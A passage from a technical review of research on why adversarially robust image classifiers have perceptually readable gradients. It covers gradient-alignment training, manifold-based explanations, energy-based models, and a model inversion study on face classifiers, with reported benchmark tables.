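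The penalty controls only the size of the gradient, yet the gradients came to resemble the photographs, much as they do after adversarial training. Across 10,000 images, the correlation between the logarithms of edge strength and gradient size at each pixel was about −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both robust ones. Matching a photograph's edges is a weaker property than the one Kaur and colleagues tested, because a gradient can trace the outline of a cat in the photograph without showing how to turn the cat into a dog. The penalty experiment therefore supports the general pattern, but doesn't establish that the penalized network would make a good image generator.

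### Training for readable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained classifiers to have readable gradients, without any adversarial examples, and then measured their robustness. For an image x with label y, their loss was

L(x, y) + λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇ₓf_t(x), g(x, t))]

Here L is the usual cross-entropy loss, f_t is the logit for class t, and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, so the extra term penalizes misalignment for every class. Unlike the penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used, this term ignores the length of the gradient.

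The difficulty is finding the target directions. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) had already used input gradients to transfer robustness from one model to another, but taking the directions from a robust classifier's gradients would have made the argument here circular. Ganz and colleagues instead tried three simple targets, each pointing from x towards a representative image of class t. The representative was an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image of the class nearest to x.

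Their fourth source was a diffusion model. Such a model estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more likely, either in general or as a member of a given class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these two directions is the direction that makes the class more likely given the image:

∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

Ganz and colleagues used medium noise levels. At low noise the two directions are almost identical and their difference has no visible meaning, while at high noise the result depends little on the particular image.

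They first checked by eye that a search with a large radius added features of the target class, then tested the classifiers with AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | L2 radius 0.5 | L∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
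| Gradients towards the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 radius 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ radius 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients produced substantial robustness, but it reduced ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training did. It outperformed adversarial training in other tests. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 46.0% for L2 adversarial training. Targets based on class averages gave 58.9%, so the extra information from the diffusion model doesn't explain the whole advantage. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1, the diffusion targets gave 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for L2 adversarial training, which had used half that radius in training. Raising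 λ made the optimized images more readable and the classifier more robust.

In the 2025 paper *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla took their targets from a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the brain that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report accuracies under AutoAttack of 57% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 23% at an L∞ radius of 8/255, close to those of the diffusion targets. But their training also rewarded stability under noise, which can produce robustness on its own, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

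### Why aligned gradients might help

The results don't establish that readable gradients cause robustness. If the gradient of a class's logit pointed straight at the same representative image from every input, the logit would depend only on the distance to that image. Faint patterns that hardly change this distance would have little effect on the logit. A classifier whose gradients are trained to point towards such targets may become robust because the targets leave out fine patterns, whether or not the targets are readable to a person.

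An experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supports this interpretation. They trained a Swin Transformer to align its gradients with the edges in each photograph. Each photograph's edge map was the target for every class, so it didn't show how to change a cat into a dog. The network still reached 35.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. It is at least evidence that gradients can help without containing visible features of the target class. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* reports that merely penalizing fine-grained patterns in the gradient more than doubled accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

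Mathematically, a classifier can also have readable gradients without being robust. Softmax probabilities don't change if we add the same quantity to every logit. We can therefore add any function h(x) to all the logits, which adds ∇h to each logit's gradient but doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so its robustness stays the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

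If all classes share a target, such as an edge map, a large enough h would satisfy the alignment term almost perfectly while leaving the classifier as fragile as before. Ganz and colleagues used targets that differ between classes, so no single h can match them all. In the edge experiment, training could have relied on h alone, but evidently it didn't, since the network became more robust. Whether readable gradients bring robustness therefore depends partly on how training produces them.

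### A fragile classifier with readable gradients

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. Optimizing a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which seemed to support the claim that the classifier was robust. Without adversarial training, the classifier kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

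Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using attacks adapted to its design. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct the paper's first version, which mistakenly allowed perturbations that were too large. The defence had masked its gradients, meaning that close to a photograph the gradient was a poor guide to the nearest misclassified image. Randomness in the input made the loss very uneven over short distances, and the rule for combining predictions worsened the problem.

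Averaging over the randomness revealed a much more regular surface at larger scales. This may explain both observations, because a search with a large radius can follow the broad slope towards "cat" and produce an image of one, while a search with a small radius gets stuck in the local unevenness and misses nearby errors. Some of the perturbations Zhang and colleagues found looked like features of the wrong class, such as a dog's, but others had no visible meaning. They also note that ME-Net, an earlier defence, had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness, and conclude that interpretability is not a reliable sign of robustness.

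Ganz and colleagues also relied on AutoAttack, which overstated this defence's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. An error that large is much less likely for their networks, which had neither random inputs nor an unusual rule for combining predictions. But attacks adapted to their training method would be better evidence than AutoAttack.

More robust classifiers still tend to have more readable gradients. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that more robust face classifiers generally had gradients with more recognizable structure, but they warned that pictures of gradients can't by themselves measure a model's vulnerability.

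### When the search supplies the readability

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognizable images of volcanoes, city skylines and national flags from models with no adversarial training. They used CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers. An image's score is the cosine between its list and the list for a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Fort had shown in 2021 that small changes to the pixels can fool CLIP, and changing the pixels directly to raise the score produces the usual meaningless patterns.

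Direct Ascent Synthesis changes the search and leaves the model alone. It builds the image from layers P_r of different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

The method enlarges each layer to full size, adds the layers, and uses the tanh function to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once. At every step, it averages over 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and with random noise added.

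A small example shows how the layers change the outcome. Suppose the search can change a block of 4 by 4 pixels through one coarse value, which moves all 16 pixels together, and through 16 fine values, which each move one pixel. Suppose also that the score responds equally strongly to brightening the whole block and to adding a checkerboard, with a gradient of size 1 at every pixel. For the uniform brightening, the coarse value has a gradient of 16 and each fine value has a gradient of 1, so each pixel moves by 17 units per step. For the checkerboard, the positive and negative gradients cancel in the coarse value, so each pixel moves by only 1 unit. The search therefore strengthens the smooth pattern 17 times faster, even though the model is equally sensitive to both.

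The layers don't rule out static, since the finest one can represent practically any image by itself. They only make the search reach smooth patterns first. The shifts and the noise do change what the search optimizes, because a pattern must now raise the score wherever it lands and whatever the noise. Kaur and colleagues also averaged a model's score over random noise, with σ = 0.25 as their lowest nonzero level against 0.2 here. Some of the readability in their experiment may therefore have come from noise during the search too. Their comparison across noise levels doesn't separate the effect of this noise from the effect of the network, since their zero-noise case used a standard network and a search without noise.

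Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding shifts and noise and using three CLIP models together gave the beginnings of structure, and adding the layers as well gave coherent pictures. They found that a single CLIP model was enough, although some worked badly for no obvious reason. The finished images had the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs, as expected from a search that favours coarse patterns.

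Earlier methods constrained the search in other ways. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) represents the image as a sum of waves. The method fixes the strength of each wave and optimizes only how the waves line up, as *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains. This gives the images a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever the classifier has learned.

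A readable image is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness if the search was constrained. Suppose a direct search over pixels gives readable images for 90% of robust classifiers and 10% of fragile ones. Seeing a readable image would then raise the odds that the classifier is robust from even to nine to one. If a constrained search gives readable images for 90% of both kinds, seeing one doesn't change the odds. Fort and Whitaker suggest that generative ability might serve as a proxy for robustness.

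The constraint is also part of the search, so anyone who can choose another search can drop it and still find the static that fools CLIP. Robust training changes the classifier itself, so the benefit remains whoever runs the search, at least for searches like those tested so far.

A readable image may still not show what the score was supposed to measure. CLIP tends to give higher scores to pictures that contain the written name of the thing described, so Fort and Whitaker had to discourage this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to the internal layers of Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images, and many of the resulting images also simply spelled out the concept.

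Wybitul and colleagues judged success by whether GPT-5, which was not used in the search, recognized the concept. Given the category as a hint, it recognized more than half of the animals made from the first layer. But many of the images GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for a person to recognize, so agreement between models is a weaker test than human recognition. A failure is also hard to interpret. The method produced almost no recognizable images of famous people, which could mean that the model's text and image representations of them don't match, or that the constraints kept the search from finding a match.

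In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately broke the connection between a classifier's optimized images and its ordinary behaviour. They gave a standard ImageNet classifier a small extra circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimized image. The modified network processes photographs as before, but otherwise steers the optimization towards a picture the designer chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that unmodified networks process optimized images largely along different internal paths from photographs. An optimized image that looks convincingly like a dog is therefore limited evidence of how the classifier will judge photographs of dogs.

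## How much robustness gives the most readable gradients

The most readable gradients should come from classifiers with intermediate robustness, because a fragile classifier has meaningless gradients and a classifier so robust that its output never changes has a gradient of zero. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found that readability does peak between these extremes. They attributed the increase before the peak to the directions in which a classifier becomes robust.

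### Directions along and away from the data

Natural images fill very little of pixel space. Researchers often model them as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. At any image x on this surface, the tangent space contains the directions in which a very small step stays on the surface, such as a slight turn of a dog's head. Adding almost any pattern of static moves the image off the surface.

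Let P be the projection onto the tangent space at x. A small change u then splits into an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part at right angles to it, u_off = u − Pu. Srinivas and colleagues call a model f relatively off-manifold robust, with constant ρ, if random noise u satisfies

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ · E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

When ρ is small, the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. A second definition concerns the gradient. It is on-manifold aligned, with constant ρ, if

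‖∇f − P∇f‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f‖²

When this ρ is small, the gradient lies almost entirely in the tangent space.

The two conditions are equivalent, with the same ρ, for Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ shrinks to zero. The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f·u. The average of (∇f·u)² over the noise is σ²‖∇f‖². With off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². The σ² cancels in the ratio of the two averages. For example, if the gradient's component along the manifold has length 3 and its off-manifold component has length 1, the averages are 10σ² and σ², and both definitions give ρ = 0.1.

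The theorem explains readability only if on-manifold gradients are readable, and there is some direct evidence that they are. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) split gradient-based explanations of digit classifiers into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and participants in a user study judged the on-manifold parts more structured. But a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, even if it is unrelated to the class.

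### What an ideal classifier's gradient contains

A Bayes-optimal classifier computes the true probability of each class given the image. The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Following any gradient on the right makes the image more typical of some class, so Srinivas and colleagues take these gradients, and therefore their combination, to lie in the tangent space. Strictly, the probabilities are zero or undefined away from the manifold, so the theory uses a slightly noisy version of the data that has a probability everywhere.

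The theory also divides each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that are statistically independent of the class. If people photograph cats and dogs against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The background part of ∇ log p(x | j) is then the same for every class. Because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to one, the formula adds this part once and subtracts it once, so it cancels and the ideal gradient changes only the animal.

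Srinivas and colleagues tested this on images of a handwritten digit with the letter "A" placed randomly above or below it. The letter is always there, so it doesn't help to identify the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The test shows which part of the image matters to the classifier, but not whether the gradient points towards realistic changes, because noise on a 3 doesn't turn it into an 8.

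Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal part of the manifold. But the signal is whatever predicts the label, and a person may not see it as part of the object. In Santurkar and colleagues' horse photographs, blue sky was apparently part of the signal, so optimizing an image toward "horse" with an ideal classifier for those photographs would also add blue sky.

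### Why a uniform penalty acts unevenly

Adversarial training, random noise and gradient penalties make no distinction between directions along the manifold and away from it. Srinivas and colleagues explain their uneven effect using a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the training objective becomes

L + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

The classification loss L depends only on the outputs for training images, which lie on the manifold. Shrinking the off-manifold gradient therefore doesn't raise L, whereas shrinking the on-manifold gradient eventually does, because it makes it harder to give cats and dogs different outputs.

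A linear model with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training data are the point (1, 0) with target 1 and the point (−1, 0) with target −1. The weight w₂ never affects a training prediction, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. Minimizing (w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²) instead gives w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, w₁ is 0.91, but with λ = 9 it falls to 0.1, and the model's outputs on the training points are a tenth of their targets.

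Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a simple nonlinear network. When the data lie in a linear subspace, standard training never changes the parts of the first-layer weights orthogonal to it. With high probability, the gradient orthogonal to the subspace then has length at least √(kℓ/2md), where ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace and k of the m neurons are active. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions lie outside, this lower bound is 0.47, however long training continues. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on the weights can make the network much more robust in these directions. The proof doesn't cover adversarial training or curved manifolds.

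Experiments on deeper networks also point to off-manifold sensitivity. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, often almost at right angles. A further reason it offers is that a well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero all along the nearby manifold, so the fastest way to raise the loss is to move away from the manifold.

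### The peak

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods (gradient penalties, random noise and adversarial training), each at a range of strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly changes the reconstruction in one direction, and the 128 directions together span the estimated tangent space. The researchers applied random perturbations of equal length inside and outside this space and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

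For readability, they compared each classifier's gradients with a diffusion model's score, the direction that makes an image more likely. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another network and agrees well with human judgments. As training strength increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
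|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falling further | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

With all three training methods, similarity rose and then fell as robustness increased. Adversarial training on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide, produced the same pattern. On full-size ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness, but none of the networks tested there were excessively robust.

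A broad peak would also explain some earlier results. Santurkar and colleagues saw almost no difference when they doubled the training radius on CIFAR-10, and Kaur and colleagues got no better pictures from networks with much stronger robustness guarantees. The most robust classifier available is therefore not necessarily the best optimization target. A steep drop in ordinary accuracy is a sign that training has gone too far.

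Off-manifold robustness helps explain why gradients first become more readable as robustness increases, but it is less helpful in explaining why they later become less readable. In the linear example, w₂ is zero for any positive λ, so the gradient points exactly along the data at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 9. The later decline likely comes from changes within the manifold. As in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example, robust training probably shrinks the gradient most in the directions where images vary least. Strong enough training would suppress fine details that belong to the class and leave only broad differences in colour and shape.

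### Where the explanation is weak

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their argument assumes that a classifier gains nothing from off-manifold sensitivity, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that many of the faint patterns behind adversarial examples predict the label. An autoencoder limited to 128 numbers loses much of an image's fine detail, so the experiments may count such patterns as off-manifold even though natural images contain them. Removing them would then reduce accuracy.

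In the toy data set of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal classifier relies mostly on the 100 weak features, so it is fragile, and its gradient mostly changes features that an observer overlooks. The data vary in all of the weak directions, so none of this fragility is off-manifold. Matching the Bayes-optimal classifier therefore gives readable gradients only if the label depends mainly on features people can see.

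The measurements are also less direct than the theorem. The estimated tangent space has 128 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so a gradient pointing in a random direction has about 96% of its squared length outside it. A network with such a gradient is equally sensitive to small random perturbations of equal length inside and outside the space. The experiments show a clear trend towards alignment, but when a network's off-manifold sensitivity falls just below its on-manifold sensitivity, most of its gradient can still lie off the manifold.

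The diffusion score is a proxy for the ideal classifier's gradient. It is the direction that makes the whole image more likely, including the background, which cancels out in the ideal gradient. The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of the gradients of all the logits. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes this sum without changing any prediction, so a high similarity does not necessarily reflect how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern with class-specific gradients and scores, but h(x) affects each of those gradients too.

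Finally, the theorem holds only for tiny changes to an image on the manifold, and a search makes large ones. Moving along a tangent eventually takes the image off any curved surface. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.1 ends only 0.005 from the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 away. Once the search has left the manifold, the theorem no longer constrains the gradient.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. This set is closer to what matters for an optimization target, because a successful search ends somewhere in it. Robust networks typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% probability on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, so a search that continues to 90% goes well past the confidence that real photographs usually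 produce. Gradients measured at photographs are therefore limited evidence of what the search will find there.

### Aligned gradients and private faces

A better optimization target helps anyone who optimizes against it, including attackers. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what the training images of a class looked like. In a face recognition classifier, each class is a person. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether aligned gradients make such attacks easier.

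Modern attacks search over the input z of a GAN trained on other people's faces, rather than changing pixels directly. A gradient step of size η on z changes the image by approximately −ηJJᵀ∇ₓL, where the matrix J records how the generated image changes with each entry of z. This change lies in the tangent space of the generator's own manifold, so the generator filters out the off-manifold part of the classifier's gradient. For standard classifiers, that part is large. Peng and colleagues found that the share of the gradient's length in the tangent space was only slightly higher than for random directions.

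They then fine-tuned a classifier that identifies 100 people from their faces, with an extra reward for gradients in the tangent space, which they estimated with a pretrained autoencoder. In the table, alignment is the share of the gradient's length that lies in this space; a random direction would score about 0.14. Attack success is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person.

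| Classifier | Alignment | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Slightly aligned | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Moderately aligned | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Strongly aligned | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

The attack at first became more successful even though the classifier became less accurate, the reverse of the usual relationship. The gain was only about three percentage points, and Peng and colleagues ran one attack per model, but attack success also rose and then fell with a second network architecture. They suggest that too much alignment makes the classifier generalize worse, leaving the attacker less to extract. They could run this training only on images 64 pixels wide, because estimating the tangent space takes too much memory for larger ones.

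To save computation, the reward was applied to the sum of the class gradients rather than to each one, but the sum can be aligned with the manifold even when the individual gradients are not. For example, if only the first coordinate lies on the manifold, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both poorly aligned, but their sum, (2, 0), is perfectly aligned. This cancellation can't explain the whole result, because alignment also rose in the gradients that the attack used.

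An attacker can improve the gradients without changing the classifier, so noisy gradients are poor protection for training data. Peng and colleagues averaged the gradient at each step over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image. Against a ResNet-18 trained on the FaceScrub data set, this raised the attack's success rate from 81.5% to 93.8%. On a larger network, a defence called BiDO had cut the original attack's success rate from 57.9% to 35.1%, but averaging raised it to 62.6%.

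### Robust features as a measure of distance

A search can target an ordinary classifier and use a separate robust network to measure how far the image has moved. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an image that would alter the classifier's decision, such as making it label a particular cat "dog".

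Distance here depends on the robust network's internal activations. If h_k(x) is the list of activations in layer k, the cost of a path through the images x₀, x₁, …, x_T is proportional to

Σ_i Σ_k w_k ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²

where w_k keeps large layers from dominating. Changes that a robust network hardly responds to, such as faint static, add little to this cost, but the path consists of images from a GAN, which limits how much static it can contain. The method has two stages:

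1. Connect the original cat to a real photograph of a dog by a path through the GAN's images, and adjust the intermediate images to minimize the cost.
2. Let the dog end of the path move as well, and minimize the cost plus the classifier's loss for "dog". At regular intervals, replace the end with the image on the path that is closest to the original cat and still classified as a dog.

Zaher and colleagues used photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals to compare this with plain gradient descent on the classifier's loss, also through the GAN. Robust FID is FID computed with a robust network's activations. The last column gives the share of the squared change, measured in robust features, that lies along the manifold.

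| Search and target | FID | Robust FID | Share along manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent, standard classifier | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.17 |
| Plain descent, robust classifier | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.74 |
| Robust path, standard classifier | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement came from making the target classifier robust. But plain gradient descent against the robust classifier still sometimes changed the animal more than necessary or produced irregular fur, even though the search was limited to images the GAN could generate. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only locally, so well-aligned gradients at the start of a long search don't ensure that later steps go in the right direction.

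The last row doesn't isolate the benefit of robust distances, because that search also starts with a real photograph of the target class and penalizes moving far. A separate comparison changed only the network that measured distance along a path between two fixed images. With a standard ResNet-50, the intermediate images faded or switched class abruptly, while with a robust one they changed smoothly. The evidence for this difference consists of example pictures. In the table, two of the three measures use robust features, which may favour a method built on them, but ordinary FID gives the same ranking.

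## A robust classifier trained to generate images as well

Zaher and colleagues kept their searches realistic by confining them to images that a GAN could produce. A classifier might not need the GAN if it were also trained on the images that a search produces. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. They took adversarially trained classifiers and trained them a little longer with an added loss that lowers the scores of images that PGD has pushed towards a class. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their best network generated images with an FID of 3.29, about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator from 2024. The same network still classified 75.78% of ordinary photographs correctly. The method depends on treating a classifier's scores as energies.

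### Class scores as energies

An energy-based model assigns each input a number called its energy, and inputs with lower energy are more likely. The probability density of an image x is exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible images. Z can't be computed for images of realistic size, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect comparisons between images or the gradient that a search follows.

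Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any classifier already contains such a model. If f(x)[y] is the score for class y, the energy of the image together with the label is

E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

Adding up exp f(x)[y] over all the labels gives the density of the image alone, apart from the factor Z. The image's own energy, called the marginal energy, is therefore

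E(x) = −log Σ_y exp f(x)[y]

E(x) is the negative of the log-sum term that Wang and colleagues dropped or reversed in their searches. The cross-entropy loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), so ordinary training depends only on the difference between the two energies. For example, if a classifier scores one image 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", and another 12 and 10, both images get an 88% probability of "dog" and the same loss. But as an energy-based model, the classifier treats the second image as about 22,000 times as likely as the first, and training on labels alone does not correct this ratio if it is wrong.

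Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to model both class probabilities and the density of images, and called it a joint energy-based model, or JEM. To raise the density of real images, training has to lower their energy and raise the energy of images drawn from the model. They drew these images by Langevin dynamics, which descends the energy gradient and adds random noise at each step. On CIFAR-10 the network had 92.9% accuracy and an FID of 38.4. But this kind of training is unstable and gives little robustness. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, measured an accuracy of only 6.11% for the published JEM under PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

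### How adversarial training flattens the energy

Zhu and colleagues used these energies to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. An adversarial example is close to a real photograph, but the energy of its correct label, E(x, y), is high. Training on the example lowers that energy, so after many rounds E(x, y) should be low and nearly flat all around each photograph.

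They checked this on CIFAR-10 by recording the energies during training. The attacks raised E(x, y) throughout, and the parameter updates that followed lowered it again. They also plotted the energy around one photograph in two random directions. With a standard classifier, the energy changed steeply and was lowest off to one side of the photograph, while with a robust classifier it was flatter and lower around the photograph. A search that descends the energy should therefore be more likely to end near realistic images, though one photograph and two directions can only illustrate this.

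The cross-entropy updates that raise the correct label's score also lower the scores of the wrong labels. Wang and colleagues' comparison of adversarial training with generative training concerns this effect on the wrong labels, so the two explanations are compatible.

Neither half teaches the network which images are likely overall. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class probability p, and a training step moves the scores directly down the loss gradient. The log-sum-exp of the scores then changes in proportion to (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The marginal energy therefore falls for some training examples and rises for others. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real network, where the change in E(x) after each update fluctuated around zero.

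They therefore used E(x, y) alone, both to find adversarial examples and to generate images, and added a term for the marginal energy to the training loss. Compared with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised the Inception Score from 7.50 to 8.80 and lowered the FID from 60.90 to 38.24. They also generated images from classifiers trained on noisy photographs, as Kaur and colleagues had done. A noise level of 24/255 gave recognizable objects, while 8/255 gave shapes that were hard to make out. This fits their explanation, because random noise is an inefficient way to find high-energy points and so has to be larger than an adversarial perturbation.

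*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the flattening idea more directly. It measures how far an attack moves the energy of a CIFAR-10 image. The average difference was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 after adversarial training. The paper's method, EB-JDAT, explicitly shrinks this difference and also aligns the energy of generated images with that of real ones. With the robust classification loss alone, the FID was 173.53. Adding the term for adversarial images lowered it to 42.57, and adding the term for generated images lowered it only slightly further, to 39.67. So most of the gain came from flattening the energy near real images. The size of the gain is uncertain, because training without either term collapsed at epoch 41, which may have inflated the 173.53.

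The best version of EB-JDAT had an FID of 27.42, with 90.39% accuracy on clean images and 66.30% under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but the detailed comparison lists that figure for a weaker PGD attack.) It was more robust than the adversarially trained networks in the comparison, including some trained with at least a million extra generated images. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test it with attacks adapted to their method, and Zhang and colleagues showed how much AutoAttack alone can overstate robustness.

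### Training on what the search finds

Flattening the energy near photographs does nothing about strange images far away from them that happen to have a low energy. Yin and colleagues' method, dual adversarial training, looks for such images and raises their energy. Each training step on ImageNet works as follows:

1. Take a labelled photograph, use PGD to find a bad perturbation within an L2 radius of 3, and compute the cross-entropy loss on the result. This is the robust classification loss.
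2. Take an unrelated photograph that shows none of the ImageNet classes, and pick an ImageNet label y at random.
3. Follow the gradient of the score for y from that photograph for up to T steps of fixed length, with no limit on the total distance. Call the result x_gen.
4. Take a real ImageNet photograph x_real and compute the generative loss, −log σ(−E(x_real)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x_gen))).
5. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

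The logistic function σ turns the negative marginal energy into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that an image is real. The generative loss is thus the usual loss for a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. The method resembles a GAN in which one network is both generator and discriminator, since the same scores guide the search and determine whether the result counts as real. If the search finds an unrealistic image with a high score, the next update lowers that score.

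*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Li and Rohde, had already used this kind of training for images without class labels. It is more stable than JEM's because images that the network already classifies correctly have little influence on the update. A real image with an energy of −5 gets a weight of 0.007, while a generated image with the same energy gets 0.993. In JEM, both would have full weight, and the energies could keep growing without limit.

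The earlier method also needed an explicit penalty to keep the gradients from growing too large. In dual adversarial training, the robust classification loss limits the gradients instead, because a classifier can resist perturbations only if its scores change slowly with the image. When Yin and colleagues replaced this loss with an ordinary classification loss, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude late in training.

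The training has two stages. Stage 1 is ordinary adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues mostly skipped by downloading robust classifiers that other researchers had trained. Stage 2 uses both losses. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values using statistics from the current batch of images. These layers made joint training oscillate, so Yin and colleagues froze the statistics at their Stage 1 values.

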